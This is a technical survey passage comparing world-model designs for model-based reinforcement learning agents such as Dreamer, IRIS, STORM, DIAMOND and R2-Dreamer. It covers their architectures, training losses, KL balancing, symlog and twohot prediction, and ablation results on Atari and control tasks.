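Dreamer's world model combines memory and randomness. At time t it has a recurrent state hₜ and a sampled code zₜ, and Hafner and colleagues define it by these relations, where x is the real image and a hat marks a prediction:

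- Recurrent state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Code when there is an image: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Code in imagination: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Discount: γ̂ₜ ~ p(γ̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from the distribution". The predicted discount is close to the usual γ when the episode is likely to continue and close to zero when it is likely to end. Another network reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ, but only during world model training.

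The function f is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. From the old state and the new inputs it computes a candidate state c and a list of gates u, each between 0 and 1, and mixes the two states entry by entry:

hₜ = (1 − u) × hₜ₋₁ + u × c

Where a gate is near 0, the old value passes through almost unchanged, so the network can retain information for many steps. If the whole state were sampled afresh at every step, that information would have to persist through a long series of random draws. A model with no sampling could predict only one future for a given series of actions.

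In each imagined step, the actor reads h and z and picks an action, and the GRU computes the next h. A small network turns this h into probabilities for the 32 categorical variables, and the model samples them all at once. Two other small networks predict the reward and the discount from the new h and z. A DreamerV2 rollout repeats this step 15 times and generates no images. DreamerV2 starts a rollout from every state in a training batch of 50 sequences with 50 steps each, which gives 2,500 parallel rollouts.

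The recurrence has two drawbacks. All the information the model keeps about the past has to fit into h, and if the GRU overwrites a detail, no later step can recover it. Training is also sequential, because the network cannot compute the fiftieth state of a recorded sequence before the forty-ninth, even though all 50 images are already in the buffer.

### IRIS: one token after another

IRIS represents a game as a sequence of tokens, with 16 tokens for each frame followed by one for the action. Its Transformer has 10 layers and covers up to 20 time steps. Attention connects every token directly to the earlier ones, so the network can use a frame from 15 steps ago without first compressing it into a summary. During training, it can process all positions of a recorded sequence at once.

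Imagination loses that parallelism. IRIS decodes the tokens of a real starting frame into an image, and the policy picks an action from it. The Transformer reads the action token and predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. It then draws the first token of the next frame, adds it to the sequence, draws the second token with the first one known, and continues to the sixteenth. In the notation of Micheli and colleagues, with zᵏ for the k-th token of a frame:

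p(next frame) = p(z¹ | past) × p(z² | past, z¹) × … × p(z¹⁶ | past, z¹, …, z¹⁵)

The decoder then draws the new frame, and the next step begins. A rollout of 20 steps takes 20 × 16 = 320 token predictions, plus an image for every step. With Dreamer's horizon of 15 steps, it would take 240 token predictions, while Dreamer needs 15 recurrent updates. These counts can't be compared directly as running times, because a pass through a 10-layer Transformer and a GRU update take different amounts of computation. Parallel hardware can't remove the waiting within a rollout, because each prediction depends on earlier ones.

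In return, the extra predictions help keep the parts of a frame consistent when several futures are possible. From one Kung Fu Master frame containing only the player, IRIS generated rollouts with different numbers and types of opponents. In Pong, Micheli and colleagues trained the model on 120 games, then gave it two real frames from a recorded sequence, followed by only the actions. It reproduced the ball, both players and the change of score pixel for pixel.

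### Attention with Dreamer's codes

A Transformer does not have to work on 16 tokens per frame. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *TransDreamer*, kept Dreamer's framework and replaced the GRU with a Transformer that reads all earlier codes and actions:

hₜ = transformer(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This was not enough to make training parallel, because Dreamer's encoder needs hₜ to compute zₜ, and the Transformer needs zₜ to compute the next h. TransDreamer removes this dependency by computing each code from its image alone, q(zₜ | xₜ), so the encoder and then the Transformer can each process a whole sequence at once. To test the effect of removing h from the encoder, Chen and colleagues made the same change to the original Dreamer and kept its GRU. It performed about as well as before, presumably because the rest of the model still uses h.

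The TransDreamer paper tests long memory with a game in which the agent has to collect coloured balls in a hidden order. Collecting a wrong ball resets the board but not the order, so it helps the agent to remember earlier attempts. With four balls on a flat grid, TransDreamer completed the order at least once in 23% of episodes and DreamerV2 in 7%.

A better policy also collects better training data, so the scores alone do not show that the world model improved. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the two world models separately on the same set of trajectories, without any policy training, and compared their predictions in a three-dimensional version of the game. The table gives how often each model correctly predicted the reward for a ball, after 80 steps of real experience:

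| Arrangement | TransDreamer | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four balls, close together | 73.2% | 50.5% |
| Four balls, further apart | 48.6% | 42.3% |
| Five balls, close together | 32.3% | 15.3% |

This is good evidence that attention helps a model use a long history. But the gain is smallest in the second row, where Chen and colleagues spaced the balls out to require longer memory. Attention may help more with relating many past events to each other than with using events from long ago.

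On simple control tasks and Atari games that need little memory, TransDreamer reached similar scores but usually learned more slowly. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because a recurrent network is biased towards the recent past, which is all that matters in such tasks. The Transformer also uses more GPU memory, so TransDreamer starts rollouts from only a random selection of states.

*TransDreamerV3* (Dongare, Kharel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar replacement in DreamerV3, but its simplified Transformer reads only the previous state and action, so the results cannot show whether access to a longer history helps. In the Atari game Freeway, the model first earned a reward after 3 million steps, compared with 12 million for DreamerV3 and under 1 million for the original TransDreamer. It also did better than DreamerV3 in Crafter, a small survival game. Dongare and colleagues attribute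 the gains to attention's advantage over the GRU's gates, but attention has little to select from in a single time step. They also changed the encoder, favoured high-reward trajectories in the replay buffer and limited the number of rollouts, and ran no ablation to separate the effects of these changes.

TWM also uses one categorical code per time step. Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023) developed it independently of IRIS and presented it in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*. Its Transformer reads the code, the action and the reward as separate tokens for each step. A history of 16 steps makes a sequence of 47 tokens, since the latest reward is not yet known. IRIS's sequences have 340 tokens, so attention over TWM's sequences takes only about a fiftieth as many comparisons.

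Robine and colleagues tested several of these choices separately, each on a small random selection of games:

- Shortening the history from 16 steps to 4 lowered the scores.
- Removing the rewards from the input lowered the scores in some games and made no difference in others, probably because the codes and actions were enough to predict what came next.
- Replacing the Transformer-XL, a variant that stores earlier results for reuse, with an ordinary Transformer cut the speed of imagination from about 39,000 to 19,900 samples a second.
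- Giving the policy the Transformer's state h as well as the code z led to equal or lower final scores.

They suspect that h changes too quickly during training for the policy to keep up. Leaving h out also lets the finished agent play without running the Transformer. On an ordinary processor, it handled 653 frames a second, compared with 213 when the policy also needed h. To make up for the missing memory, TWM encodes four stacked frames into each code, which is enough to show motion.

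In an example from the game Assault, most of TWM's attention weight fell on the current action and the last three states. Some went to older states and to two large rewards, and hardly any to older actions. In Freeway, the model gave more weight to the past when a car hit the player. So most predictions seem to need only the recent past, with occasional exceptions.

### Fewer predictions per frame

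*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shortens the sequence further, to one token per time step, by using a small network to merge the code and the action. From the Transformer's output h, three other networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the probabilities for all 32 variables of the next code. Zhang and colleagues argue that treating states, actions and rewards as equal tokens, as TWM does, may make its predictions worse as well as slow it down.

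STORM scores higher than TWM on average, but that doesn't settle the argument about tokens, because the agents also differ in how they train their policies and in what inputs the policies receive. STORM's policy reads both z and h, the combination that did not help in TWM. Perhaps h is more stable in STORM, or DreamerV3's way of training a policy works better with h as an input.

Drawing all 32 variables at once brings back the risk of mismatched variables, which IRIS avoids. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) addresses this in GIT-STORM. GIT-STORM replaces the small network that outputs all the probabilities together with a masked generator, which learns to fill in hidden parts of the code from the rest. The generator can therefore draw some variables first and then draw the others to match. This takes several passes per step, but fewer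 than one per variable. The paper also changes how the model combines codes with actions, which let both STORM and GIT-STORM learn control tasks with continuous actions.

Delta-IRIS (2024), from the IRIS team, takes another approach. Its autoencoder receives the earlier frames and actions along with the new frame, so the tokens only have to encode what the past does not already determine. If the player presses "left" and moves left, the decoder can infer the movement from the action without needing a token for it. Four tokens per frame are then enough, instead of 16, which cuts the number of sequential predictions by a factor of four. SimPLe's random bits are similar in that they also encode only what the recent frames do not determine.

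But tokens that describe changes are harder to predict from. To locate an enemy, for example, the Transformer would have to add up all the enemy's past movements. Delta-IRIS therefore also gives the Transformer a continuous summary of each frame. The summary is only an input, so the model does not have to generate it token by token.

REM, from *Improving Token-Based World Models with Parallel Observation Prediction* (2024), keeps a full set of tokens for each frame but predicts them all in one pass. It appends learned placeholders to the history, one for each token of the next frame, and the network fills them in at once. The network is a RetNet, a relative of the Transformer that can also summarise its history in a recurrent state. This design made imagination about 15 times faster than in earlier token-based agents. On a subset of the Atari games, predicting the tokens in sequence instead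 gave about the same scores. The agreement between tokens that IRIS achieves with 320 predictions therefore does not seem to matter much for learning a policy, at least in those games.

Simulus (2025) builds on REM and leaves this prediction method mostly unchanged. It adds separate tokenisers for different kinds of input, a reward for exploring situations the model predicts poorly, more frequent training on recorded data where the model's errors are large, and classification losses for rewards and values. In its ablations, the individual additions contributed to performance and worked best together. A large gain of one whole agent over another can therefore come from choices that have little to do with how the network predicts the next frame.

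### Predicting more than one step ahead

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network can predict the next code well by copying most of the current one. It may then learn little about how the game will develop. TWISTER, introduced in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), also trains its Transformer to predict several steps ahead.

From its state at time t and the actions that follow, the model produces a vector p, its guess at the representation of a later frame. It then has to pick out the true frame's vector e⁺ from a set that also contains vectors of other frames. With s for the similarity between two vectors, the loss is

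L = −log [ exp s(p, e⁺) / Σ exp s(p, e) ]

where the sum runs over the whole set. The loss is low when p is much more similar to the right vector than to the wrong ones. The actions are essential, because the situation several steps ahead depends on what the agent does in between. Without them, the model would have to guess the policy's choices as well as the game's response.

TWISTER uses the extra contrastive task only in training and still predicts one code per step in imagination, so the task adds no computation there. The paper compares TWISTER with SimPLe, DreamerV3 and other Transformer-based agents, and leaves out agents that search, to judge the world model itself. The agents it is compared with also differ from TWISTER in other ways, so removing the contrastive loss from TWISTER tests that loss better than comparing final scores does.

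### Generating frames by diffusion

The latent designs all discard part of the image before making a prediction. DIAMOND (2024), from a group that included the three developers of IRIS, predicts pixels instead of a latent code. SimPLe also predicted pixels, but DIAMOND does so with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

To train it, DIAMOND takes a real next frame x and adds random noise ε, scaled by a noise level σ. A network D receives the noisy frame, the noise level and a context c made up of the last four frames and actions, and learns to restore the original:

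L = E‖D(x + σε, σ, c) − x‖²

To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and runs D repeatedly, removing part of the noise each time. DIAMOND runs D three times per frame, so a 15-step rollout takes 45 passes. The policy receives the generated frames. A separate recurrent network predicts the reward and the end of the episode.

Denoising in several passes lets a diffusion model predict uncertain events sharply. In the first pass, the input is all noise and contains no information about which future to draw. The network therefore minimises squared error by outputting the average of the possible frames, which is the same blur a deterministic predictor produces. The next pass starts from a partly cleaned image, in which leftover noise happens to make one possibility more likely, and the network can sharpen that one. The DIAMOND paper illustrates this with Boxing. With a single pass,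 the opponent was blurred because its next move was uncertain, while the agent's own boxer was sharp because the model was given its action. With more passes, the opponent was also sharp.

Diffusion models often need dozens of passes, which would be far too slow for training a policy. The usual method also trains the network to predict the noise instead of the clean image. At high noise levels this is almost trivial because the input is nearly all noise, so the network learns little about predicting the image from the context. DIAMOND uses a formulation that avoids this problem. In long rollouts with few passes, its frames stayed stable, while those from the usual method soon became incoherent.

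The central argument for DIAMOND is that small visual details matter because rewards often depend on them. An enemy and a reward can differ by only a few pixels. In IRIS's rollouts of Asterix, an object switched between enemy and reward from one frame to the next, and in Breakout the bricks and the score changed inconsistently. DIAMOND kept such details consistent and did particularly well in Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner, where they are important.

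The images support the claim that DIAMOND draws details more reliably. It is less certain that these details explain its scores, because DIAMOND and IRIS differ in their predictor, their memory and the input to their policy. The 64-token experiment with IRIS is a cleaner test because it changed only the number of tokens, but its results were mixed.

Breakout also shows that discrete codes do not necessarily lose a small object. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, IRIS scored 84 there, DreamerV3 31, TWM 20 and STORM 16. STORM did better in games with large or numerous objects, such as Ms. Pac-Man. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness in Pong and Breakout to the autoencoder, which easily misses a single small ball, and to the random sampling of the code, which may disturb the attention weights. It may also matter that TWM and STORM reconstruct each frame from its code alone, whereas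 Dreamer's decoder can also use h. But IRIS also reconstructs frames from their codes alone, and it did far better in Breakout with a slightly smaller code, so how the autoencoder uses its bits seems to matter more than how many it has.

### Memory, detail and speed

| Agent | Past available to the predictor | Predictions in sequence per imagined step | Images in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Four frames | 16 groups of bits, then one frame | Yes |
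| Dreamer, versions 1 to 3 | The whole sequence, compressed into h | 1 | No |
| IRIS | Up to 20 steps, directly | 16 tokens, then one decoding | Yes |
| TransDreamer | Earlier codes and actions, directly | 1 | No |
| TWM | 16 steps, directly, plus stored results | 1 | No |
| STORM | Earlier codes and actions, directly | 1 | No |
| Delta-IRIS | Earlier frames and actions | 4 tokens, then one decoding | Yes |
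| REM | Earlier tokens and actions | 1 pass for all tokens | No |
| DIAMOND | Four frames | 3 denoising passes | Yes |

Models that make more predictions per step tend to train more slowly, according to speeds that Zhang and colleagues compiled for one type of graphics card. STORM trained on 11.9 frames a second, DreamerV3 on 9.3, TWM on 5.6 and IRIS on 0.7, although the last two figures are estimates from other hardware. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* reports that IRIS is almost 14 times slower than DreamerV3, and attributes this to a policy that works on pixels. That can only be part of the explanation, since IRIS also makes 16 token predictions per step, while Dreamer makes one recurrent update.

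A common argument for Transformers is that they can train on all steps of a sequence in parallel, which a GRU cannot, but STORM's speed advantage over DreamerV3 is only about 28%. An agent of this kind also spends much of its time in imagination, where every design has to proceed step by step. Switching from a GRU to a Transformer matters less for speed than cutting the number of predictions per frame from 16 to one.

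Predicting more detail is usually slower because it requires extra tokens, denoising passes or image decoding. DIAMOND needs 3 sequential passes per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS, but each pass processes a full image. A compact code is probably enough for a game with large, distinct objects. If the reward depends on a few pixels, the agent needs either a more detailed picture or an autoencoder that happens to preserve those pixels.

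Longer memory is the hardest of the three benefits to judge from Atari. SimPLe and DIAMOND predict most games tolerably well from four frames, and TWM's attention falls mainly on the last few steps. But TWM scored lower when its history was cut from 16 steps to 4, so the steps in between matter too. For memory longer than 16 steps, the best evidence comes from TransDreamer's hidden-order task, which was designed to reward memory. The GRU's compressed state seems to have been enough for ordinary Atari play, which may be why DreamerV3 could keep it while others moved to attention. Dreamer 4, whose Minecraft tasks run much longer, replaced the RSSM with a Transformer that generates its codes using a fast method related to diffusion.

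## Training the world model: what it must predict and how its losses are kept in balance

A world model has to predict the next frame or code, the reward and usually the end of the episode, and each prediction has its own loss. These losses differ greatly in size because a frame has thousands of pixels and a time step has only one reward. An agent that added up all the errors would therefore train mostly on the picture, especially its largest areas.

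### SimPLe: ignoring pixels that are nearly right

SimPLe's loss for a pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct brightness. Its frames have 105 × 80 = 8,400 pixels. Suppose that, in one colour channel, the network assigns 98% probability to the correct value of each of 8,000 background pixels, but only 5% to the correct value of each of the four pixels that make up a ball. The background contributes 8,000 × 0.0202, or about 162, to the loss, and the ball about 4 × 3.0 = 12. More than 90% of their combined loss comes from background pixels that the network already predicts almost perfectly.

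Kaiser and colleagues therefore replace each pixel's loss with max(loss, 0.03). Since −ln 0.97 is about 0.03, a pixel stops producing a gradient once the network assigns more than 97% probability to its correct value. In the example, only the ball's pixels still produce a gradient, because all 8,000 background pixels are past that threshold. For a version of the model that outputs brightness as a single number, they use the squared error with a minimum of 10, which ignores errors of up to about three brightness levels out of 256.

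The SimPLe paper reports that clipping the loss was crucial both for predicting the rewards in a sequence correctly and for training a policy that worked in the real game. Its explanation about large backgrounds is a conjecture.

### IRIS: two separate losses

IRIS trains its autoencoder on the reconstruction loss described earlier. It trains its Transformer on a separate loss, which sums the errors in predicting the next tokens, the reward and the end of the episode. No gradient passes from the Transformer to the autoencoder.

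This separation removes one balancing problem. If the two networks shared a loss, training could make the tokens easy to predict by leaving information out of them, and the designer would have to choose how strongly to discourage that. The disadvantage is that rewards cannot influence the tokens. Even if a small object determines the score, the autoencoder preserves it only as far as the reconstruction loss requires.

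### Dreamer: one joint loss

Dreamer trains all parts of its world model together. In DreamerV2, the loss for one time step is

L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(γ | h, z) + β KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

Here x is the image, r the reward and γ the discount. The model has to predict all three from h and z, so their loss terms make the latent state informative. The image term amounts to the squared error summed over the pixels. The last term compares the encoder's distribution q, which uses the image, with the predictor's distribution p, which does not.

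KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another:

KL[ q ‖ p ] = Σ q(i) ln( q(i) / p(i) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i. The divergence is zero if the distributions are equal, and it grows when outcomes that are likely under q have a low probability under p. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

In some games, one of two equally likely opponents is about to appear. Once the opponent is on the screen, the encoder can assign it a probability of 1, so q = (1, 0). The predictor receives only h, so its best prediction is p = (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 nats, which is the information the image adds to h.

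The KL term affects both distributions:

- **The predictor** moves towards the encoder's distribution. This is how it learns to generate codes in imagination, since no other term in the loss trains it.
- **The encoder** moves towards the predictor's distribution, which means recording less that is hard to predict. In the example it could reduce the divergence to zero by leaving the opponent out of the code. But then the decoder could not draw the opponent and the image loss would rise.

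A detail therefore stays in the code only if it lowers the other losses by more than it raises the KL loss. Hafner and colleagues argue that this pressure on the encoder makes the model more robust to unfamiliar inputs and encourages it to reuse information from earlier steps, which helps it learn long-term dependencies. Too much pressure removes details that matter for the game, while too little leaves so much unpredictable detail in the code that imagined rollouts stop resembling real ones. DreamerV2 needed a different KL weight β for each kind of task, 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control.

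### KL balancing

Early in training the predictor is poor, and an ordinary KL term pulls the encoder towards its bad guesses. The encoder can then lower the loss by making its codes vaguer, when it would be better for the predictor to improve. DreamerV2 prevents this by splitting the term in two:

0.8 × KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ] + 0.2 × KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ]

As before, sg stops the gradient. The part with weight 0.8 trains only the predictor, and the part with weight 0.2 trains only the encoder. Both parts have the same value before weighting, so their weighted sum equals the ordinary KL term. Only the gradients change, with the predictor's weighted four times as heavily as the encoder's.

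In the ablation on 55 Atari games, DreamerV2 scored higher with KL balancing than without it on 44 games, lower on 6 and about the same on 5. Removing KL balancing, which takes two lines of code to implement, lowered the median human-normalised score from 1.64 to 0.84.

### Free bits and the uniform mixture

DreamerV3 gives the two parts separate weights and puts a floor under each. In the notation of Hafner and colleagues:

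- L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)
- L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])
- L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])
- L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The flag c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, replaces DreamerV2's discount. The loss term that trains the predictor now has ten times the weight of the term that trains the encoder.

The floor of 1 nat is a technique called free bits. Without it, the model can fall into a degenerate solution in which the code is trivial to predict because it contains almost nothing about the image. Below 1 nat, max(1, KL) is constant and has no gradient, so this term stops pushing the encoder to discard information. The opponent in the example contributes 0.69 nats, which would not be penalised if nothing else in the frame were surprising. The 1 nat threshold applies to the whole code, however, so the 32 categorical variables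 share it. SimPLe's clipping also stops training on an error once it is small enough.

Free bits also help DreamerV3 use the same loss weights for every task. Hafner and colleagues explain that a detailed three-dimensional scene needs strong regularisation of the encoder, because much of the detail is irrelevant to control, while a simple game in which single pixels matter needs weak regularisation. Combining free bits with a small regularisation weight of 0.1 worked for both.

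The 1% uniform mixture in DreamerV3's codes limits spikes in the KL loss, which Hafner and colleagues saw in earlier experiments. Without it, if the predictor gives almost all the probability to one class and the encoder favours another, the loss can become enormous and disrupt training. With the mixture and 64 classes, a wrong prediction of one variable adds at most −ln(0.01 / 64), or about 8.8 nats, to the loss.

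DreamerV3 also limits the gradients. If the norm of the gradient for a weight matrix exceeds 30% of the norm of the matrix, the optimiser scales the gradient down. This limit depends on the network's weights, not on the loss, so it does not need adjusting when a loss or its coefficient changes.

### Symlog: predicting numbers of any size

Rewards and sensor readings vary in scale between environments. One game may give 1 point for a success and another 1,000. The gradient of squared error is proportional to the distance between prediction and target, so an untrained network that predicts 0 gets a gradient 1,000 times larger in the second game. According to Hafner and colleagues, training with such targets can diverge. They rejected two common remedies. Absolute-error and Huber losses, whose gradients stop growing for large errors, make learning stagnate, and dividing targets by running statistics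 keeps changing what the network has to predict.

DreamerV3 instead compresses large numbers with a function called symlog, and its inverse, symexp, restores them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) (exp(|x|) − 1)

For example, symlog(1000) is about 6.91, symlog(−1000) is about −6.91, and symlog(1) is about 0.69. The gradients for targets of 1,000 and 1 differ by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand. Targets near zero hardly change, since symlog(0.1) is about 0.095. An ordinary logarithm would not work because it is undefined for negative numbers.

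DreamerV3 applies symlog to observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint positions, both when the encoder reads them and when the decoder reconstructs them. Images don't need it because pixel values have a fixed range.

### Symexp twohot: predicting uncertain rewards

Symlog with squared error can misestimate the mean when the target is random. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is 5. The best single prediction under squared error is the average of symlog(0) = 0 and symlog(10) = 2.40, which is 1.20. Converting this back with symexp gives about 2.3, less than half the true mean.

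For rewards and values, DreamerV3 uses the symexp twohot loss, which treats predicting a number as classification. The network outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, called bins, from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or roughly −485 million to 485 million. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the ends. The predicted number is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

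To train the network, DreamerV3 writes the target as weights on the two nearest bins. Imagine bins at symexp of the whole numbers (the real ones are closer together). A target of 10 falls between symexp(2) = 6.39 and symexp(3) = 19.09. The weights are:

- lower bin: (19.09 − 10) / (19.09 − 6.39) ≈ 0.72
- upper bin: (10 − 6.39) / (19.09 − 6.39) ≈ 0.28

The weighted average is 0.72 × 6.39 + 0.28 × 19.09, which is 10 apart from rounding. The loss is the cross-entropy between these weights and the network's probabilities. In the example with a reward of 0 or 10, the best prediction gives 0.50 to the bin at 0, 0.36 to the bin at 6.39 and 0.14 to the bin at 19.09. Its average is 5, the expected reward.

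The size of the gradient depends only on the probabilities, so a reward of a million doesn't produce a larger gradient than a reward of 1. One sentence in the DreamerV3 paper mentions the symlog squared loss for the reward predictor, but its more detailed descriptions all specify the twohot loss.

A randomly initialised network may predict large rewards that do not exist, which delays learning. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues initialise the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero. Every bin then has the same probability, the positive and negative bins cancel, and the first predictions are zero. The outermost bins are so large that rounding errors could upset this cancellation, so the program adds up the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, before combining them.

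### What the ablations found

Hafner and colleagues tested these techniques on 14 varied tasks by removing them one at a time. Each contributed to DreamerV3's average performance. KL balancing with free bits mattered most, followed by return normalisation, which belongs to policy training, and the symexp twohot loss. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, as would be expected if each prevents a particular failure, so someone building an agent for a single environment may not need all of them.

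A second ablation on the same 14 tasks tested which predictions shape the model's latent state. One version stopped the gradients from reconstructing observations from changing the latent state, and the other stopped the gradients from predicting rewards and values. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks.

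DreamerV2 had shown the same pattern on 55 Atari games. Without gradients from the images, it scored lower on 51 games, and its median human-normalised score fell from 1.64 to 0.04, barely better than random play. Without gradients from the rewards, it scored lower on 22 games, higher on 15 and about the same on 18. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state not tailored to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. They also note that a model that learns mainly from observations could train in advance on data without rewards.

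An image provides thousands of numbers to predict at every step, while the reward is zero at many steps, so we would expect the model to learn more from images. These ablations removed the image loss without replacing it, so they show that the model needs a richer target than rewards, but not whether pixels are the best one.

### The case against reconstructing pixels

Reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, regardless of its relevance to the task. In a 64 × 64 frame, a ball that covers one pixel makes up 1/4,096 of the image. This probably explains DreamerV2's failure in Video Pinball. The model also uses capacity on textures and shadows that don't affect rewards, and the decoder takes time to train.

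A moving background makes the problem worse, because the decoder cannot store it in its weights the way it stores fixed scenery. If a video of traffic plays behind a simulated robot, every frame contains new details over a large area, and the model can reduce its loss more by encoding the traffic than by encoding the robot.

The ablations showed that removing the decoder without replacing it does not work. The replacement also has to prevent collapse, in which the encoder produces the same code for every image. Such a code is perfectly predictable but useless because it carries no information about the image. Reconstruction prevents collapse because a decoder cannot reconstruct different images from identical codes.

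### MuDreamer and DreamerPro: moving backgrounds

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces reconstruction in DreamerV3 with two other predictions. The model predicts the value of each state, an idea taken from MuZero. It also predicts which action the agent took, given the latent state before the action and the image after it. Predicting the action teaches the model what the agent can change on the screen, even when rewards are rare. To prevent collapse, MuDreamer uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature so that it varies across a batch of examples.

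DreamerPro (2022) learns by sorting images into clusters. It shifts copies of an image a few pixels in random directions and trains the model to assign them to the same cluster. It also trains the model to spread the images in a batch evenly over the clusters, which keeps different images apart.

Burchi and Timofte tested both agents on 20 simulated control tasks with driving videos as the background, using different videos for training and evaluation. They also included DreamerV3 and TPC in the comparison. TPC is an agent trained to distinguish the correct future latent state from incorrect ones.

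| Task with video background | MuDreamer | DreamerPro | TPC | DreamerV3 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 904.5 | 437.5 | 451.5 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| Finger Turn Easy | 229.4 | 232.4 | 479.5 | 197.8 | 48.8 |
| Hopper Stand | 5.4 | 296.5 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 517.0 | 445.2 | 372.8 | 83.6 | 47.9 |

DreamerV3 did little better than a random policy because its reconstructions captured the general appearance of the background but left out the robot's body. A separately trained decoder could draw the body from MuDreamer's latent state, against a plain or blurred background.

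The evidence that reconstruction fails in this setting is strong, but the ranking of the other three agents is less certain. Burchi and Timofte ran only three seeds per task, and they used the official version of DreamerPro, which builds on DreamerV2, while MuDreamer builds on DreamerV3. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, rebuilt DreamerPro on DreamerV3 and found that it performed better.

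The case for MuDreamer is weaker with ordinary backgrounds. Its mean score on the 20 tasks was 785, compared with 740 for DreamerV3, but the 740 comes from an early version of the DreamerV3 paper. A later version lists a mean of 861 with the same number of steps, although DreamerV3's median of 786 is still below MuDreamer's median of 850. MuDreamer did about as well as DreamerV3 on Atari 100k. It also saved little time, taking just under 14 hours on one control task, compared with 15 for DreamerV3.

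In Burchi and Timofte's ablations on the ordinary tasks, removing MuDreamer's new parts lowered its mean score. The score fell from 785 to 629 without value prediction, to 648 without action prediction and to 505 without both. Without batch normalisation it fell to 690, and the encoder's features became constant on some tasks.

The KL weights also needed retuning. MuDreamer uses a weight of 0.95 for the predictor's side and 0.05 for the encoder's. Raising the encoder's weight to 0.2, with 0.8 for the predictor, lowered the mean to 604. Setting the encoder's weight to zero lowered the mean to 714 and caused spikes in the losses. Training may be this sensitive to the weights because, without reconstruction, less of the loss counteracts the KL term's pressure to discard information.

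### R2-Dreamer: very small objects

Randomly shifted images help DreamerPro, but the shifts can push a small object out of the frame or blur information about its exact position. Morihira and colleagues built R2-Dreamer to work without them. They changed only the representation loss of DreamerV3. In place of the decoder, a single linear layer converts the latent state into a vector k, and training makes k match the vector e that the encoder computes from the image. For a batch of examples, they calculate the correlation C_ij between feature i of k and feature j of e, and minimise

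L = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ C_ij²

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum is zero when every feature of k is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in e, which a constant code cannot achieve. The second discourages different features from carrying the same information. This loss comes from Barlow Twins, a method for learning from images that also relies on altered copies. R2-Dreamer does not need such copies, because the image and the latent state already give two descriptions of the same moment.

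R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. To test how well agents handle small details, Morihira and colleagues made five control tasks with important objects shrunk to a few pixels. For example, they shrank a robot arm's target to a third of its usual size and the ball in the cup-and-ball task to a twelfth. R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2 on these five tasks. Morihira and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the weakness that their method addresses, so the results are only weak evidence of how often that weakness matters in practice.

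Their tests isolate the effect of random shifts by changing nothing else. On the standard tasks, adding shifts to R2-Dreamer hardly helped, but removing them from DreamerPro made its performance collapse almost to that of a Dreamer with no visual loss. On the tasks with tiny objects, adding shifts made R2-Dreamer much worse.

R2-Dreamer also trains faster. A million steps of one walking task took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for DreamerV3 in the same code and 10.4 for DreamerPro. The official DreamerV3 program took 6.6 hours, 1.5 times as long as R2-Dreamer. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to cope well with moving backgrounds, but have not tested this.

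### Predicting the next representation

R2-Dreamer compares the latent state with the current image. Two other agents from March 2026 predict a representation of the next image instead.

In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) point out that Dreamer already predicts its own representations through the KL term, but the targets are random, discrete codes. They also train the model to predict a continuous vector u, which the encoder computes from the image alone. A small network predicts u from the recurrent state h before the image is available. The loss is −cos(sg(u), û), where û is the prediction, and it is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. To avoid collapse, they stop the gradient at the target (sg) and give the predicting networks a higher learning rate so that they keep up with changes in the encoder.

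The agent was tested on the survival game Crafter, where earlier agents without reconstruction had done badly. Crafter's score rewards discovering rare achievements more than repeating easy ones.

| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | not given |

Dreamer-CDP's higher Crafter score than DreamerV3's could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less reward, so the two perform roughly equally. Its improvement over the other agents without reconstruction is much clearer. Hauri and Zenke suggest that MuDreamer does badly because actions in Crafter give a weak learning signal.

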